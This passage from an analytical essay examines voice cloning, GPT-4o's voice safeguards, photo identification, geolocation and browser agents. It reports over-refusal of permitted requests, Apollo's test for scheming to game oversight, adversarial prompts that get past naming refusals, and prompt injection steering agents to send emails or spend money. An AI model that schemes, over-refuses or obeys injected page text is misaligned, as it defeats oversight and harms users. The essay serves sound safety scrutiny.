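Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Le and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to a crude step in their method. The classifier scored short windows of sound and averaged them, so a mostly genuine clip looked genuine. A better method might recover some of the lost accuracy. Still, detecting lightly edited clips is important, because changing a few words in a real interview can do as much damage as inventing the whole interview. The classifier was also trained on Voicebox's own output, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on a rival model's output.

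Microsoft's VALL-E, from January 2023, could clone a voice from a three-second sample. It represents speech as audio codec tokens, in 75 sets of eight per second, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 tokens. One network reads the text and the sample and predicts the first token of each new set in sequence, and a second network predicts the other seven. The output keeps the sample's voice because the model is continuing a sequence that began in that voice.

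VALL-E sometimes became unstable or got stuck in endless repetition. VALL-E 2, published in June 2024, fixes this by checking each predicted audio code against the recent ones. If the code has come up too often, the program replaces it with one drawn at random from the model's full probability distribution. Chen and colleagues reported that the new model had reached "human parity", meaning its output scored better than real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. They limited the claim to LibriSpeech and VCTK, two datasets of people reading aloud, so the result doesn't show that the model could convincingly imitate someone in a phone conversation with a relative.

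Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, with no plans for a product or wider access. It also lists risks such as impersonation and fooling voice identification, but Microsoft did not say outright that it was withholding the model because of them. SiliconANGLE (2023) did give misuse as the reason Microsoft had kept the first VALL-E from the public. In its experiments, Microsoft assumed that the speaker had agreed. For real-world use, it wanted a procedure to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech, similar to what OpenAI had proposed three months before.

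Withholding a model while publishing its method stops casual users but not those equipped to rebuild it. By mid-2024, Chen and colleagues could already list several systems that had adopted or improved on VALL-E's approach, some from other research groups.

### ElevenLabs sells cloning openly

ElevenLabs, a start-up whose founders had worked at Google and Palantir, instead released voice cloning to the public. Its public test version opened on January 23, 2023, according to Gizmodo, and included Voice Lab, a feature that cloned voices from small audio samples. A week later the company wrote on Twitter that it had had a "crazy weekend" and was seeing more and more misuse.

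Vice found that members of the internet forum 4chan appeared to have used the product to make celebrities such as the podcaster Joe Rogan say racist things. The most widely shared clips included fake audio of the actress Emma Watson reading from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and of President Biden announcing that he would send troops to Ukraine, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*. ElevenLabs did not confirm any particular case. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported that many of the posts mentioned the company and that some users claimed it had banned them.

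ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, and blamed the abuse on free, anonymous accounts. By February 1 it had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and release a tool to detect audio made with its software, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

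Requiring payment makes it easier to trace someone who misuses a cloned voice, and it probably deters people who want to make a quick, cruel joke, but it does not show that the person in the recording has agreed. The price was not much of an obstacle either. In 2024 a reporter at GZERO Media paid $22 for a plan that included "professional voice cloning" and about two hours of generated speech a month. The cloning required at least ten minutes of audio, far more than Voice Engine needed, but there are hours of recordings of any politician.

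### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received an automated phone call in which a voice like President Biden's said Democrats should save their votes for November. In fact, voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. Authorities were still investigating when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March.

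The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States, found that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents in the primary, but said he had acted on his own to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Paul Carpenter, a magician, told NBC News that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs and that Kramer had paid him to do it.

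The FCC also found that the calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, a penalty it could have imposed even if he had hired a human impressionist. But it had also ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI voices. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

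People on both sides of the debate over withholding can cite this case. It showed that a cloned voice could reach thousands of voters just before an election, but it happened while OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were withholding their cloning tools from the public.

### Should a developer withhold what others sell?

Fraud was the developers' most practical reason for caution. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, cited a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that voice clones can help with impostor scams, extortion and financial fraud. Scammers had already posed as relatives who needed money. The company also found mentions of voice cloning on a criminal forum from as early as 2015, before the technology used AI, so demand existed long before the tools were good.

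Critics replied that criminals could buy similar tools elsewhere. In *Voice Engine*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user called the decision "very strange" because commercial and open-source systems could already do the same thing. Others thought ElevenLabs had slightly better quality. If they were right, OpenAI's decision to withhold its model did almost nothing to limit fraudsters.

A defender of the decision can answer that the number and size of sellers both matter. ChatGPT had far more users than ElevenLabs, and many people who would never look for a cloning service might try a button in an app they already had. Another user on the forum thought releasing the model would add risk for no good reason. He pointed out that the New York Times had sued OpenAI over its articles and left most of the industry alone, because "that's where the money is at". On this view, OpenAI was partly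 protecting itself. That may well be true, but the threat of lawsuits also gives a company a good reason to prevent harm.

OpenAI also wanted to avoid adding to the trouble in 2024, when 64 countries held elections. GZERO Media described a fake recording in which a supposed backer scolded Anies Baswedan, a candidate in Indonesia. The article also noted that Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, had used AI to deliver a campaign address from prison. Withholding the technology can therefore also silence legitimate political speech. OpenAI gave no date after which it could release the model, although one would expect such a date if elections were the main concern.

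The argument that society needed time to adapt is harder to judge. A delay helps only if banks, lawmakers and the public use it, and OpenAI could only demonstrate the model and urge them to act, which it did. Some forum users suspected that the warnings were marketing, and compared them with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of fake news and spam. But another user recalled that GPT-2 had become a favourite tool for "premium spam". The comparison therefore shows that holding a model back for a while did not prevent the misuse, not that the fears were empty.

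The most serious objection to withholding these models concerns people who had lost their speech or were losing it. All three developers mentioned them as likely beneficiaries. Le and colleagues wrote of patients whose larynx had been removed, and Liu, in *VALL-E 2*, a post for Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, named people with aphasia or ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech. Yet neither company offered its model to patients. OpenAI did reach some through Lifespan and Livox, but its ban on tools for individual users also excluded people who only wanted to copy their own voices and needed no one else's consent, such as someone newly diagnosed with ALS who had months left to speak.

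The developers' supporters can reply that if cloning was already on sale, as the critics say, patients could buy it too, and withholding it hindered them as little as it hindered fraudsters. This argument holds for a patient who has enough good recordings, can pay, and speaks a language that the seller supports. It is weaker for someone like the girl at Lifespan, whose doctors had only a school video, although ElevenLabs could also make simpler clones from short samples. Nobody has published a count of the patients who went without or of the frauds that withholding prevented, so neither side can show that its concern matters more.

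A rule that let people copy only their own voices would have addressed much of this, and OpenAI did later open custom voices to customers. But the usual proof is a consent recording of the speaker reading a set phrase, which people who can no longer speak cannot make. In the Lifespan pilot, doctors who knew the patient could confirm whose voice was in the video. An automatic sign-up page cannot do this, so these patients still need a hospital or another trusted party to vouch for them.

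## 2024: GPT-4o speaks, in preset voices only

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, about six weeks after explaining why it was withholding Voice Engine's custom voices. The new assistant could detect emotion and sing on command, according to NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024). OpenAI first released GPT-4o with text output and held back its voice for more testing. By August 8, when OpenAI published the model's system card, some ChatGPT users were trying the voice in a limited early release called Advanced Voice Mode.

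### The model sometimes answered in the user's voice

In a recording that OpenAI published with the card, the model suddenly calls out "No!" and then, without being asked to imitate anyone, continues the sentence in a voice much like that of the red teamer talking to it. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* described such lapses as brief and rare, but OpenAI gave no count.

OpenAI linked some of the cases to very short and often inaudible messages from the user. A cough may produce one, as may road noise when a driver uses the phone hands-free. Spoken conversations also have more turns than typed ones, and more of them are cut off or garbled. OpenAI did not explain why such messages lead to imitation, but a likely reason is that an almost empty turn leaves it unclear who should speak next, so the model continues the user's side of the conversation.

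Hearing a second of your own voice from a phone is unsettling but does little damage. The bigger concern was that GPT-4o could evidently copy a voice it had only just heard, which is the ability OpenAI was withholding in Voice Engine. If ChatGPT's many users could use this ability at will, they could upload a clip of someone else and have the model give a speech in that person's voice.

### Training first, then a check on the sound

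The defence that OpenAI described works in four steps:

1. OpenAI makes a small set of preset voices with voice actors, and the user can choose only from these.
2. During the later rounds of training, each example includes a sample of an approved voice in the system message, and the model answer is in that voice. The model learns to follow the sample and ignore other voices in the conversation.
3. While the model is speaking, a separate output classifier compares the sound with the preset voice that the user chose.
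4. If the two do not match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

The training makes a wrong voice unlikely, and the classifier is meant to catch the cases where training fails. It compares the output with the specific voice the user chose, so someone who picked Juniper should not hear Cove, another preset.

OpenAI tested the classifier on speech in other preset voices, on clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and on various human recordings. It reported these results:

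| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

OpenAI wrote that the classifier caught all "meaningful" deviations, but did not say what makes a deviation meaningful or how many the test contained. Even if a classifier catches all *n* deviations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. That is 3% for 100 deviations and 0.1% for 3,000.

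A precision of 0.96 means that four alarms in 100 went off while the model was using the right voice. The share of false alarms is probably higher in everyday use, where real deviations are rarer than in a test. Each false alarm cuts off a user who did nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that this happened more often than necessary in languages other than English, and treated it as a product quality problem.

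The figure for other languages comes from a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken. There is no published figure for Icelandic, for example. OpenAI warned that results differ between languages, which it had noticed in recordings from its multilingual red teamers.

OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk of unauthorized voice generation was "minimal". This seems fair for accidental imitation, which is rare and nearly always caught. The classifier checks audio that is already streaming, so the listener may hear a few words in the wrong voice, but these do little harm. OpenAI did not publish how long the classifier takes to react. A fraudster needs much longer passages, so even a slightly slow classifier would be a serious obstacle.

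However, this conclusion holds only where the classifier is running. OpenAI wrote that unintentional voice generation remained a weakness of the model. Its risk assessment focused on ChatGPT, and outside testers were still examining the version for software developers when the card came out. The word "minimal" therefore describes the risk in ChatGPT rather than in GPT-4o itself.

### What the model may say about a speaker

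OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker from the sound of their voice. The model may still use what the speaker says, so it can repeat a name the speaker gives or recognise a famous quotation. For example, if a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago" and the user asks who the speaker is, the model should answer Abraham Lincoln, but it should decline to identify a celebrity reading an ordinary sentence.

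The model should refuse to make ungrounded inferences about a speaker, including their race, occupation, religion, politics, attractiveness and criminal history. It should answer questions about accent or nationality, but with a hedge, such as "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." OpenAI's rules for images classed race as a sensitive trait instead, since a photo can plausibly show it, but OpenAI judged that a voice cannot.

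OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the released one:

| Share of correct responses | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answers a request to identify a speaker when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles a question about traits correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The released model still answered about one in 50 of the requests it should have refused. OpenAI did not report whether the names it gave were right. A wrong name can be worse than a right one, for example if someone is trying to find out who left a threatening message. The model also refused 17% of the requests it should have answered. Users lose only the source of a quotation in these cases, which is a modest sacrifice for privacy.

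The score for traits is the lowest and the hardest to interpret, because it combines refusals and hedged answers in one number. If half the questions were about things like intelligence and half were about accents, a score of 84% could mean that the model refused every question about intelligence but mishandled 32% of those about accents. It could also mean that the model handled every accent question correctly but judged people's intelligence in response to 32% of the questions about it. The second failure would be more serious, because the model would be making baseless judgements about people rather than annoying a few language learners. Separate scores for refusals and hedged answers would have shown which failure occurred.

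### Synthetic speakers and written transcripts

OpenAI reused its large collections of written test questions to test GPT-4o's speech. Voice Engine read each question aloud, GPT-4o replied in speech, and OpenAI scored the words of the reply. OpenAI examined the audio itself only when necessary, as in the tests of the voice classifier.

This method produced the comparison between text and speech. OpenAI wanted to know whether a request that the model refuses in writing would get through if someone spoke it. The PDF and the web version of the card give different answers:

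| Measure | PDF: text | PDF: audio | Web version: text | Web version: audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that were not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The appendix of the PDF matches the web version, so OpenAI's document is inconsistent, and neither version explains why. The gap between text and speech is small in both sets of figures, which supports the claim that refusals carried over from text to speech. But the two sets differ on how safe the model was. About seven in 100 spoken responses were unsafe in the first set, and almost none were in the second.

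OpenAI also used Voice Engine to test whether GPT-4o treats speakers with different voices equally. It collected 27 English voice samples from men and women from many countries, had Voice Engine read the test questions in each voice, and compared the results with those for three of OpenAI's preset voices. The model's refusals did not vary with the voice. It did slightly worse on questions of knowledge and common sense with the 27 voices than with the preset ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test did not cover speech in other languages, such as Hindi spoken with a regional accent.

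OpenAI acknowledged drawbacks to testing with synthetic speech. Voice Engine reads some material badly, such as mathematics questions full of symbols, so a wrong answer may result from the reading rather than from GPT-4o. OpenAI left out or rewrote such questions. A more serious problem is that Voice Engine produces clear speech with no background noise, while real users mumble, shout and talk in crowded cafés.

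Noise, echoes and interruptions also seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safety behaviour, but OpenAI did not publish how often this happened. This was arguably the most important gap in the results, because an attacker needs no technical skill to turn on a fan or talk over the model. The published figures probably reflect the model's performance under good conditions.

Scoring transcripts also misses sounds that contain no words. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech by checking a transcript of the user's speech, and noted that these measures were not designed for moans, screams or gunshots. It had some evidence that the model refused to make sound effects in general. It built filters to detect and block music in the output, mainly to avoid reproducing copyrighted songs. It also instructed the model not to sing during the early release, although singing had been part of its appeal in May. Red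 teamers also noticed that the model sometimes spoke other languages with a foreign accent, which a transcript would not show either.

### Who tested the model

More than 100 outside red teamers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI organised the work in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Kind of conversation |
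|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | One exchange at a time, in audio and text |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Single exchanges and longer conversations, with images added |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with better safeguards | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Candidates for the final release | Live conversations with sound and video, in the iPhone app |

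The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part in more than one. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases. In the last phase, they used the model as a customer would, by talking to it on a phone in real time.

The red teamers' main job was to find problems that OpenAI had not thought of. OpenAI then turned their findings into scored tests and sometimes used the findings to generate extra training data. This seems a sensible division of labour, since people are good at finding surprises and automated tests can repeat the same question thousands of times. But OpenAI chose the testers. It also did not publish how many attempts they made or how many succeeded, so readers know what kinds of failure the testers found but not how hard those failures were to produce.

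The card also covers tests by two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research. METR tested whether GPT-4o could carry out long tasks on its own in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and OpenAI reported that METR found no significant increase over GPT-4. (The card lists 86 tasks in the PDF and 77 on the web.) Apollo looked for the abilities needed for scheming, which it defines as gaming human oversight to achieve a goal. It thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

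Neither organisation tested the voice safeguards. The classifier's perfect recall and the 98% refusal rate are figures from OpenAI alone.

### Is a spoken argument more persuasive?

Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Text models have the same weakness, but some testers worried that people would find a falsehood more convincing if the model delivered it with feeling. OpenAI did not test this directly, but it ran a large experiment on whether the voice could change people's political opinions.

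More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states where three election forecasters agreed that the Senate race was safe for one party. OpenAI presumably chose those states so that the experiment could not tip a close election. The participants listened to a recording or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured how far their preferences between hypothetical parties moved, and asked again a week later:

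| Effect on party preference | GPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, immediately afterwards | 5.74% | 8.85% |
| Recording, immediately afterwards | 6.08% | 7.82% |
| Conversation, one week later | 0.82% | 1.78% |
| Recording, one week later | −0.72% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations were 65% as persuasive as human ones, and its recordings were 78% as persuasive. Unlike people, GPT-4o was no more persuasive in conversation than in a recording, which suggests that in 2024 it was poor at responding to what a particular listener had said. However, the gap between its two scores is small, and OpenAI gave no margins of error.

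Most of the effect had faded after a week, for both humans and the model. OpenAI played participants clips arguing the opposite side only after the second survey, so the clips did not cause the decline. The negative figure for recordings is probably noise around zero.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion. It rated text slightly higher, at the bottom of its medium band, because the model's articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional human writing in three of 12 comparisons, though not overall.

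The experiment exposed each person only once to a political message, so it provides little evidence about fraud or about an assistant that someone talks to every evening for a year. OpenAI had noticed testers saying things like "This is our last day together" to the model, and that kind of bond could give a voice more influence than a stranger has. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and later voices could be more persuasive.

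### When an approved voice sounds like someone else

OpenAI's classifier checks whether GPT-4o's output matches its approved voice. It does not prevent the approved voice itself from sounding like someone who never agreed to take part. OpenAI faced a complaint about such a resemblance within days of the May announcement.

In the demonstration, GPT-4o spoke in a preset voice called Sky, one of five that ChatGPT had offered since September 2023. The voice reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Sam Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on the day of the launch. OpenAI paused the voice on May 19.

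Johansson responded the next day in a statement that Quartz published in full. She wrote that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, saying that people would find her voice comforting, and that she had declined for personal reasons. He contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI released the product before they could talk. She was angry that he would "pursue a voice that sounded so eerily similar to mine". Her lawyers sent two letters asking exactly how OpenAI had made Sky, and the company then "reluctantly" withdrew it.

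According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting team issued a call for actors on May 10, 2023, and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The team shortlisted 14, and OpenAI chose five and recorded them in June and July. By this account, Altman first spoke to Johansson on September 11, after those recordings, to offer her a place as a sixth voice. Altman said Sky's voice belonged to a different actress and "was never intended to resemble" Johansson's. He apologised for not communicating better. OpenAI would not name the actress, to protect her privacy.

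Both sides agree that Altman asked Johansson twice and did not get her consent, but they disagree about whether the likeness was intentional. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports OpenAI's account of the order of events. Its reporters spoke to people involved in the casting, read documents and heard brief recordings of the Sky actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

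OpenAI had supplied the documents itself, but inventing the agent, the casting directors and the recordings as well would have been hard. It is therefore very unlikely that OpenAI hired a substitute after Johansson refused, though someone could have had her in mind from the start. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made the final choice and said she had not known what Johansson sounded like. According to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), it remained unknown whether Altman had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as an inspiration.

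For that article, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses, using several AI models that measure how alike two voices are. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, though Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored closer. The models estimated the same vocal tract length for Johansson and Sky, but Sky's voice was slightly higher, less breathy and more expressive. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, called the two voices "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reported a separate comparison that found no match.

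The 98% figure is less damning than it sounds, because when any voice is compared with 600 others, about 12 of them will be in the closest 2%. People were suspicious because one of those few belonged to Johansson, whom Altman had twice tried to hire. Analyzing the sound cannot settle that suspicion, because it cannot show what a casting director was hoping for. The records did not end the matter in public either. Two years later, *The Future Is Always Listening* (Wright, 2026) still described the voice as "suspiciously similar" to Johansson's.

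OpenAI said that AI voices should not "deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". This rule forbids copying but allows resemblance, which is reasonable because a ban on resemblance would let famous people shut less famous ones out of work for sounding like them. The woman who voiced Sky was using her natural voice. She said that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson, and that the backlash sometimes felt personal.

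But the rule gives little protection to people whose voices are imitated or seem to be. Listeners who hear Johansson's voice in Sky will assume she took part, whatever OpenAI intended. Outsiders also cannot determine intent by listening, so they have to rely on records that the company may not share.

Lawyers told The Washington Post that both intent and resemblance could matter in court. One compared the case to that of the singer Bette Midler, who won against Ford in the 1980s after the company hired an impersonator for advertisements she had refused to appear in. OpenAI's position looks stronger than Ford's because it hired its actress before approaching Johansson, and the actress used her natural voice. OpenAI would still have had to explain Altman's post and his late call to Johansson's agent.

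In March 2024, OpenAI had proposed a stricter standard for other people, a "no-go voice list" that would block any voice too similar to a prominent figure's, whatever the customer intended. OpenAI did not mention such a check on its own voices when it described how it cast Sky. A comparison with well-known actresses before the launch might have flagged Johansson, the one actress OpenAI had tried to hire, along with Hathaway, Russell and perhaps a dozen others. OpenAI would then have had to decide which of those likenesses mattered.

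## 2024 to 2026: Naming faces, finding places and acting on screens

OpenAI wrote its 2023 rules on photographs for a model that described pictures. By 2025 its models could also crop and enlarge a photo, search the web for what it showed, and operate a computer by looking at the screen. Other companies were putting AI cameras into glasses or letting users alter a photo of a real person by typing a sentence.

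### Who may be named

OpenAI still trained its models to refuse to name people in photos or to make ungrounded inferences about them. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published refusal rates for two new models, o3 and o4-mini, and the older o1. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Share of requests refused | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a person, ordinary requests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
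| Naming a person, adversarial requests | 95% | 88% | 77% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial requests | 92% | 81% | 82% |

o1 failed to refuse almost a quarter of adversarial requests for a name, which are written to get around the refusal, and o3 failed to refuse one in 20. That is a clear improvement, but a determined user can keep rephrasing. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, 14 attempts would give better than even odds of success. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts or how often the models refused harmless questions about people.

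A model that names someone may also get facts about them wrong. In a separate OpenAI test with questions about people, o3 made up answers 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1.

These models are now more than a year old. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on disallowed requests that combine text and images, using tests the company introduced with its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It gives no separate rate for naming people, so the 95% for o3 may not hold for the current flagship.

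Anthropic's documentation prohibits Claude from naming people in images but does not report how often Claude complies. The August 2025 version makes no exception for celebrities or the long dead. The rule covers only naming, so it does not settle whether Claude may judge that two photos show the same person, which OpenAI had forbidden GPT-4V to do. This matters because Anthropic encourages developers to submit several images together for comparison.

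Neither company's wording makes clear whether a model may give a name that appears in the picture, such as in a caption or on a conference badge. For voices, OpenAI allows GPT-4o to repeat a name that the speaker gives. By the same logic, a model should be free to read a badge, which anyone looking at the photo could do. But web search makes this exception much wider. If a user uploads a photo of a stranger running a marathon, a model could read the number on the runner's shirt and find the name in the race results, which would identify the runner just as recognising their face would.

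Google and Meta appear to be more permissive, at least with famous people. Given a street photo of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his wife Priscilla Chan, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named both correctly. Meta's Llama 4 Scout named both but in the wrong order, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined. Mistral Small 3.2, from a French developer, mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. OpenAI had feared this kind of error in 2023. A single photo of a celebrity couple is little evidence of how these models treat private people, but it does show that Google had become much more permissive since 2023, when its chatbot Bard deleted photos of people.

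Limits on describing people seem to have loosened more than limits on naming them, as the VISTA audit suggested. OpenAI's April 2025 tests on questions about people covered only naming them and making ungrounded inferences about them, not describing traits such as age and race. The main dispute about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has been over how it alters photos of people rather than whom it names.

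### Face recognition in camera glasses

Glasses with a camera could check the face of everyone the wearer meets, while a chatbot can check only the photos that people upload. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its smart glasses, possibly within the year. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, the feature, known internally as "Name Tag", would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. In an internal memo, Meta noted that privacy advocates would be busy with other issues in a "dynamic political environment".

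Meta also considered releasing the feature first at a conference for the blind, who could use it to learn, for example, who has just walked into a room. But launching it there would not make it any safer for bystanders once Meta sold it to everyone. The privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to block the feature, calling it a grave risk to privacy, safety and civil liberties.

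In June, WIRED found inactive face-recognition software in Meta AI, the glasses' companion app. According to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*, the software would turn a face into a biometric signature, compare it with signatures stored on the user's phone, and alert the wearer to a match. Core parts were in the app as early as January, and people had downloaded the app more than 50 million times.

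Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report. Its vice president of communications called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Constantin reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) that Meta had said the software "does not exist". The removal shows little about Meta's plans, because the company could restore the code in any later update.

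Meta gave a fuller answer in September, after two families sued, accusing the company of taking faceprints from Facebook and Instagram photos and storing them for Name Tag. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026), Meta said that the suit was without merit, that nothing had reached consumers, and that it had made no final decision. It added, "we are not building a universal face database."

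If Meta keeps to that, its glasses will not name every passer-by. They could still recognise a smaller group, such as the wearer's friends, which would fit the design WIRED found. That would be much less dangerous than a tool for identifying strangers, and it would do most of what blind users want. But the friends may not have agreed to have their faces stored either.

The glasses have a small white light that warns people when the wearer takes a photo or records a video, and Meta has disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs whose owners tampered with the light. But on newer models the light stays off when the wearer asks the AI about something in view, according to Biometric Update's *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters*. Meta says this is because the image goes to the AI and not to the wearer's gallery, and that these features do not currently use face recognition. If Meta added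 Name Tag to these features without changing the light, a stranger would get no sign that the glasses were checking their face.

### How reasoning changed geolocation

Soon after OpenAI released o3, users began asking it to play GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street-level photo was taken. In a test for Xataka On's *Some People Are Using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to Find the Location*, the system identified a specific street in Chicago from a screenshot.

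Earlier models had to answer from one look at the photo, in which a distant shop sign might be a blur. A reasoning model with tools can crop out the sign, enlarge it, read the name, search for branches of that shop and check which street matches the other buildings. Enlargement helps because the network processes images in patches. With 32-pixel patches, a sign 64 pixels wide spans only two patches, but after an eightfold enlargement it spans 16. With search, the model also no longer has to remember the street from its training.

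In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI presented cropping and web search as strengths of the models. The card's safety evaluations do not cover geolocation, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4V for it in 2023, when the ability was weaker. The closest safeguards in the card are refusing to name people and refusing to give out sensitive personal data. o3 scored 100% on OpenAI's standard test of the second. Neither safeguard necessarily stops a model from working out where someone lives.

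Outside researchers tested 14 models on real-world photos in *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), published the same month, and found no explicit mechanism in the models' reasoning for avoiding sensitive clues. They attribute the risk to the models' skill with visual clues and to a lack of training on privacy. They also found that hints from the user helped the models find the place, which is worrying because a stalker often already knows the town or workplace of the person they are looking for.

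Two studies from June 2025 suggest that success in locating an image depends heavily on a few clues. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used 300 images and concluded that the models probably look for one decisive clue rather than narrowing the location down gradually. A model that recognises only Spanish colonial architecture may guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, and miss by thousands of kilometres.

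*AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on photos of places in South Korea and found that all of them struggled to locate photos from the image alone. Given captions with explicit location information, o3 and Gemini placed more than 45% of the photos within one kilometre. Vague captions, such as one mentioning a convenience store near a subway, gave mixed results.

Newer figures come from *Not Where You Think* (2026), an October study of two of the cheaper reasoning models. The researchers ran a geolocation method called GeoTrace on both:

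| Result | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Photos located at street level | 25.71% | 16.95% |
| Photos located within 25 km | 58.48% | 48.38% |
| Median error | 9.24 km | 28.86 km |
| Mean error | 520.93 km | 1,320.72 km |

The mean and the median differ so much because a few guesses are on the wrong continent. Suppose a model misplaces five photos by 1, 4, 9, 30 and 2,560 km. Its median error is 9 km and its mean error is about 521 km, close to the figures for Gemini-3-Flash. The median describes a typical photo better. For privacy, the most important figure is the share of photos located at street level, because a guess that is off by 9 km is not accurate enough to find a house.

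These figures look far better than the earlier ones for GPT-4o, but the studies used different photos and measures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Finding where a photo was taken also has many good uses. Journalists do it to check whether a video of an air strike is genuine, and families do it with old holiday pictures. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that OpenAI was demonstrating geospatial uses in May 2025, a month after releasing o3. A complete ban would prevent these uses, and people could still find locations with another model or with help from volunteers.

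The case for limits is strongest when the photo shows a private home and the user wants an exact address. A developer could have the model name only the city, which would satisfy most tourists. This would frustrate a journalist who needs the exact building, but professionals could get wider access through an approved account. A city-level limit would not protect someone hiding from a former partner in a village, because the village's name may be enough to find them. Account monitoring might catch some of the cases that this limit misses.

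### When a screen gives instructions

In January 2025 OpenAI previewed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the agent interprets screenshots and works with the buttons, menus and text fields it finds there. It can order groceries or buy tickets on websites that have no API.

The same network processes the user's request and the words on the screen, and it has to learn which to obey. This leaves it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a web page or inside a picture is presented as an instruction. A chatbot that follows such text may produce a bad answer, but an agent may send an email or spend money. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* warned that instructions on third-party websites could mislead the model in this way, and that some mistakes would be hard to reverse.

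OpenAI relies on several defences. It trains its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above those on a web page. It also trains newer models to resist attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The agent refuses some high-risk tasks and asks for approval before important actions. For a later version of Operator based on o3, OpenAI combined such training and approval requests with a monitor that reads the screenshots and a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision.

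The latest results in the OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections resisted, in OpenAI's automated test | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Injections that succeed within 15 attempts, in Gray Swan's test | 27.0% | 8.5% |
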